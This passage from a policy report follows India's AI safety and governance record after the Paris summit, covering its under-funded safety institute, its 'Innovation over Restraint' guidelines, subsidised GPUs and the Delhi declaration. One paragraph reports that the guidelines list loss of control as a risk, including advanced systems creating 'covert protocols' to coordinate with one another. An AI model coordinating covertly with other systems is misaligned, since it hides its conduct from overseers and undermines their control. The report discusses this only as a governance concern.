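Britain and the United States had nearly opposite objections to the statement. A British spokesperson told the Financial Times, as quoted by CSIS, that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". More on security might have satisfied Britain. The Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, which were the passages India and France cared about most. Vice-President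 JD Vance told the summit that he was "not here to talk about AI safety" and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

Britain's explanation did not convince everyone. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that Britain should strongly consider staying out if the United States did. His advice suggests that staying close to Washington may also have mattered, but the government did not give this as a reason. The Independent reported in *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* that the prime minister's spokesman said only that Britain would sign what was in its "national interests". The fact-checking charity Full Fact argued in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that the refusal damaged Britain's standing.

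One drawback of the refusals for India was that a text about sharing the benefits of AI lacked the support of the two countries with the most to share. Most of the leading frontier developers were based there.

### The charge that Paris sidelined risk

Criticism of the statement began before the summit opened. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called the leaked draft "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk", and Bradley complained that it had nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Transformer added that the signatories did little about present-day harms either, beyond setting up observatories to study them. Krishnamurthy noted that the International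 AI Safety Report, which the Bletchley countries had commissioned, was discussed by its scientists at a side event.

Bouverot, speaking for France, had already dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence". The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* used the phrase more gently, promising a "shift from science fiction to reality" by demystifying the technology and showing its uses. Bouverot's dismissal is hard to reconcile with the Bletchley Declaration, which France had signed.

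India's answer was more careful. Asked before the summit about China's DeepSeek, Misri said that India wanted "a positive agenda" in Paris, and named responsible development and equitable access as its concerns. Krishnan told PTI that the summit had dwelt on opportunities more than on harms, which he called a "re-balancing of the approach towards AI". He added that existing Indian laws were enough to deal with misrepresentation by deepfake. His point was about the balance between opportunities and harms, and he did not deny that AI is dangerous. The point has some force, because the Bletchley signatories had done little more for developing countries than welcome other people's programmes.

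But the summit could have struck a better balance without dropping the thresholds. The ministers' statement at Seoul had covered both capacity-building and severe risks, and India had agreed to both. As co-chair in Paris, India was better placed than most signatories to ask what had happened to the proposals, but neither Modi in his two addresses nor Krishnan in his briefing raised them.

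## What India did about safety and access afterwards

India could start testing models at home without internationally agreed thresholds. In Seoul, the ten countries in the leaders' track had proposed a network of AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Other governments then had to decide whether to create their own institutes. In August 2024, Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that India's part in the ministers' statement suggested a "political appetite" for one.

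### The argument over a safety institute

Chaudhuri found opinion in India divided that September. Supporters wanted an institute on India's own terms that could be a bridge between rich countries and the Global South and encourage other developing countries to follow. They did not want rich countries alone to set the norms of AI safety. They also thought an institute could give the government AI testing skills it did not necessarily have.

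Skeptical policymakers and people in industry asked whether the institute would become another regulator in a field that already involved many ministries, and whether India was considering it only because the West wanted it to.

Chaudhuri traced much of the first doubt to the belief, mostly wrong, that safety institutes make rules. Britain's institute was a directorate inside a ministry, the American one worked on standards and Singapore's was part of a university, and none of them could issue binding regulations. The second doubt was better founded, since the plan for a network did come from a group that didn't include India. But experts told Chaudhuri that this group might well set global standards for AI safety, and staying out would not have protected India from them.

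Chaudhuri suggested leaving regulation to the ministries and building something closer to a laboratory, in a technology university or an incubator. Technologists from Kenya or Nauru could work there alongside Germans and Americans, using cheap Indian computing.

### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

In December 2024 the government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, that it had consulted industry, academics, civil society and international organisations on the institute's scope and operating model (Rajya Sabha, 2024). Vaishnaw announced the institute on 30 January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit, at a press briefing mainly about cheap computing and plans for an Indian AI model (Press Information Bureau, *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place*, 2025).

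The institute has a "hub and spoke" design, with the hub inside the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme. Universities and companies join by taking on projects. Vaishnaw announced no regulatory powers for the institute, which should have reassured the doubters. The design relies on universities, as Chaudhuri proposed, but leaves out the foreign technologists.

The government had already listed the institute's first eight projects for parliament in December, before the institute existed. They include work on machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model, and on reducing bias, protecting privacy, explaining a model's outputs and auditing algorithms. A second call for proposals added watermarking, deepfake detection, risk assessment and tools for stress testing. Most of this work addresses harm to users. None of the first eight projects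 examines whether a model could evade human control or help someone make a biological weapon, the dangers India had recognised at Seoul. Researchers could adapt the stress-testing tools from the second call for that purpose.

The safety budget is very small. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, gave parliament the figures in 2024, and Elets eGov's *IndiaAI Mission* reproduced them. The whole mission has ₹10,371.92 crore (a crore is ten million), or roughly $1.2 billion. Its "Safe & Trusted AI" pillar, which includes the institute, has ₹20.46 crore, or about $2.4 million. That is 0.2% of the total, and computing receives more than 220 times as much. SuperKalam's *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (2026), an exam-preparation page, instead credits the safety pillar with the mission's entire ₹10,371 crore. Unless the government has raised the original allocation,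 the pillar can pay for university projects but hardly for a team that could test frontier models.

There is little sign of output from the institute so far. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), written by a committee for MeitY, called it "recently established" in November 2025 and asked the government to give it adequate resources. An official explainer from February 2026, Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), repeats the request. Neither document mentions a test of a frontier model. In March 2026 New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, was still describing tools and frameworks under development.

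In October 2026, twenty months after Vaishnaw's announcement, Hindustan Times published an opinion article titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). India already had one on paper, but it evidently had little visibility. A few days later Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, which runs the machine unlearning project, complained of a lack of Indian benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reported the remark.

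### Outside the international network

The network that the leaders planned in their Seoul Statement of Intent began work in November 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. India is not a member. Kenya, a developing country, joined from outside the leaders' track, so India's absence from that track does not explain its absence from the network. The reason may be that India had no institute in November 2024, but it has had one since January 2025.

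MeitY's committee seems to have expected India to take part in the network, since its guidelines gave the institute the job of representing India there and putting forward the country's views on "scale, diversity and inclusion". The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and concentrates on testing methods. According to CAISI (2026), the American member, the network's discussions were due to continue at the Delhi summit in February 2026. India hosted that summit but was not on the network's list of members.

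### From prior permission to "Innovation over Restraint"

In March 2024, four months after Bletchley, MeitY came closest to controlling AI models before their release. On 1 March it issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users models that were unreliable or still being tested, and to label the output as possibly unreliable. Start-up founders and investors protested, and Chandrasekhar replied that the ministry had large platforms in mind. On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory with a version that kept the labels but dropped the need for permission.

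The first version was stricter than anything India had signed at Bletchley. But it set no test for a model to pass, and India had no safety institute to run one, so permission would have depended on the judgement of officials.

The next attempt took far longer. An expert subcommittee drafted a report on AI governance, and MeitY received more than 2,500 comments on it. In July 2025 the ministry appointed a committee to write the final guidelines. Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the international safety report's advisory panel, chaired the committee, and Abhishek Singh of MeitY was a member.

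The committee adopted seven principles, including "Innovation over Restraint", which means that responsible innovation should come before caution, other things being equal. The committee advised against a separate AI law "at this stage", preferring to apply existing laws on data, consumers and crime. It wanted each sector's regulator to regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. The regulators were to focus on "real and present harm" and avoid mandatory approvals or licences unless necessary, which would rule out most schemes like the first March advisory.

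This reverses the emphasis of Chandrasekhar's warning at Bletchley that innovation had got ahead of regulation. The committee proposed a national database of AI incidents and a risk framework based on "empirical evidence of harm", which can be collected only after some harm has occurred.

The policy in the guidelines, though, mostly continues the position India took in spring 2023, before Bletchley. The Bletchley speech and the first March advisory look like exceptions to India's fairly steady reluctance to regulate.

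The committee went further than ministers had in 2023 on loss of control, which it listed among the main risks of AI. It described how advanced systems might create "covert protocols" to coordinate with one another. It recommended human review at critical decision points, with audit trails and regular monitoring in critical sectors. It also suggested automatic circuit breakers where a system acts too fast for a person to intervene, as in high-speed trading. These safeguards are for people who use AI systems. The committee wanted the safety institute to "test and evaluate AI systems for risks", but it did not propose that anyone test a frontier model for dangerous abilities before its release.

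The government has at times made the guidelines sound stricter than they are. In December 2025 the Press Information Bureau (2025) said that they "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems", but the guidelines cannot forbid anything by themselves. Sector regulators are responsible for enforcement, using their existing powers. Most of the new measures are voluntary, though the committee expected some to become compulsory as the industry matured.

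India was more willing to make new law for a harm its citizens were already suffering than for one experts were predicting. At the time of the Paris summit, Krishnan had thought existing law sufficient for deepfakes, but the government later made binding rules on them. By February 2026 it had amended its rules for online platforms to cover AI-generated content, with shorter deadlines for taking it down, according to the Press Information Bureau's explainer.

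### Subsidised computing, mainly for Indians

India's record on access is much stronger, at least at home. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, and its largest item is a pool of GPUs, the chips that developers use to train and run AI models. Private cloud companies own most of the chips and bid to rent out each type. The lowest bid sets the price, and other bidders can join if they match it. The government pays 40% of the user's bill. In January 2025 the Press Information Bureau gave a price of ₹150 an hour for high-end computing, which the subsidy reduces to ₹90, or about a dollar. It put the usual price abroad at $2.50 to $3.

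The government had secured 18,693 GPUs for the pool by January 2025, of which about 10,000 were ready for use, and 38,231 by the end of August. The official figure in February 2026 was still "over 38,000", with a target of 100,000. Vaishnaw's ministry compared the January total with the 2,000 GPUs it said DeepSeek had used for training and the 25,000 it said ChatGPT had needed. This comparison makes India's position look better than it is, because a company training a model can use all its chips at once, while India is dividing its pool among many start-ups, universities and public bodies.

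The mission also supports Indian companies that build their own models. By August 2025 it had chosen four start-ups and planned to cover up to a quarter of their computing costs, partly through grants but mostly in exchange for equity.

Whether other developing countries can use the chips is less clear. When MeitY invited cloud companies to bid, it listed the eligible users as academia, small businesses, start-ups, researchers, governments, public agencies and "other entities approved by IndiaAI". The last category could include foreign users, such as a university in Nairobi, but the ministry did not mention them, and the call for proposals to build models was for work on Indian data sets.

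In the guidelines, the committee argued that Global South countries with little computing power could do as India does and build cheap AI services on digital public infrastructure, such as identity and payment systems. It also argued that India's approach to governance could serve as a model for them. Like Modi's offer in Paris, this advice shares India's expertise but does little about the shortage of computing power.

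### The Delhi declaration

At the Paris summit, Modi offered to host the next one, which took place in New Delhi in February 2026 as the AI Impact Summit. Ninety countries endorsed its declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026), as did the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. In Paris, 58 countries had signed. India was the only South Asian country among them, but Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka also endorsed the Delhi declaration. So did China, Russia, and the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris.

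The declaration had wide support but commits its signatories to very little. They "take note of" a voluntary, non-binding Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is meant to promote access to basic AI resources. They recognise the importance of making these resources more affordable but pledge no money or computing power. Although India had campaigned for the Global South for more than two years, the declaration names neither the Global South nor developing countries.

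The Delhi text also omits some of the wording that the Americans disliked in Paris, including "inclusive" and "diversity", and its signatories endorse "industry-led voluntary measures". That may have made it easier for Washington to sign. It is less clear what satisfied Britain, which had wanted more on national security, since the text contains only a remark that understanding the "potential security aspects" of AI remains important.

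The declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". It has a section on "Secure and Trusted AI" but does not mention weapons, loss of control or the risk thresholds planned at Seoul.

The main product of that section is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice for making AI systems trustworthy. Ravindran chaired the working group behind it, with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan. In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, a Carnegie India podcast from that June (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), Ravindran explained that developing countries lack data sets and benchmarks for testing AI in their own conditions. The Seoul ministers had already recognised this gap in safety work.

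The Commons had not yet opened when he spoke, and it had not received enough money to develop its own tests. For the time being it would collect other people's work. His group also wrote a guidance note listing issues that a national AI policy should cover, and 22 countries endorsed the note. He said almost none of them would have supported a more prescriptive text.

### The dispute over safety in Delhi

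Critics, especially in the Western press, said the Delhi summit had continued the move away from safety. Ravindran disagreed. According to the podcast's summary, he said more than 60% of the events dealt with "safety, trust, and cross-border collaboration".

The claim in the transcript is looser: "more than 60 percent, I would say" of events and discussions were about "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". He was giving an impression from memory and defending a summit he had helped to run. More importantly, his figure combines access with safety. The critics complained that access had replaced safety, and a combined figure can't show whether they were right.

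Even a careful count of what people talked about could show only that participants had not forgotten safety, and that critics would be wrong to say they had. The declaration is better evidence of whether governments agreed to do anything about it.

Ravindran's other argument is more persuasive. He said that where people need AI for basic health care and education, it makes little sense to begin with "a 0.0001 percent existential risk", and that governments should work out safeguards as they introduce the technology. He gave no basis for the figure, which was presumably rhetorical. But a government that must decide next year whether to put a chatbot in rural clinics needs tests of whether it gives safe advice in Tamil. His argument is a reason to add such tests to the agenda, but not a reason to remove frontier risk from the text.

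AI companies made separate promises in Delhi, called the Frontier AI Commitments. They agreed to publish data on how people use their models and to pay attention to the Global South, though two companies declined to sign. The usage data will do little to show whether a model is dangerous, but Ravindran valued it because governments need it to plan for changes in employment, which he counts as part of safety.

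### India's position since mid-2026

By June, Ravindran was worried about frontier models himself. New systems could find and exploit software flaws on their own, which he said was "alarming" if India was complacent. He said the country depended on other people's models for its defence because Indian developers "did not focus on this at the beginning". He thought India should try to join the two countries that control the most capable models, and could use access to its large market as leverage in the meantime.

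The official message changed less. At a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva on 7 July, Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, called for human oversight and the prevention of misuse. He also said that developing countries had to close "glaring capacity gaps" before they could take a meaningful part in governing AI, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026).

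India was selective about where it pursued these aims. It stayed out of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China set up in Shanghai with 29 participating countries. An opinion article in The Week, *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), warned that this could leave India isolated as others shaped the norms. But in November India joined the United States, Britain, Japan and six other countries in the San Francisco Declaration, which is mainly about secure supply chains for AI. One of its five proposed areas of work is AI security and resilience, according to IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026). India now belonged to a small American-led group on AI, though this one was not set up to test models.

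At home, officials began to speak more about safety rules. On 7 October Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, said India must take part in international talks on them. The next day Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on regulating AI within a month. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) described the paper as the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework, which builds legal requirements into the technology. The paper's subjects included user harm, as in 2023, and Vaishnaw singled out deepfakes as a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society", according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026).

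The consultation paper, part of the ministry's plans for regulation, did not appear that month. In early December, three years after Bletchley, MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, as reported in Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).
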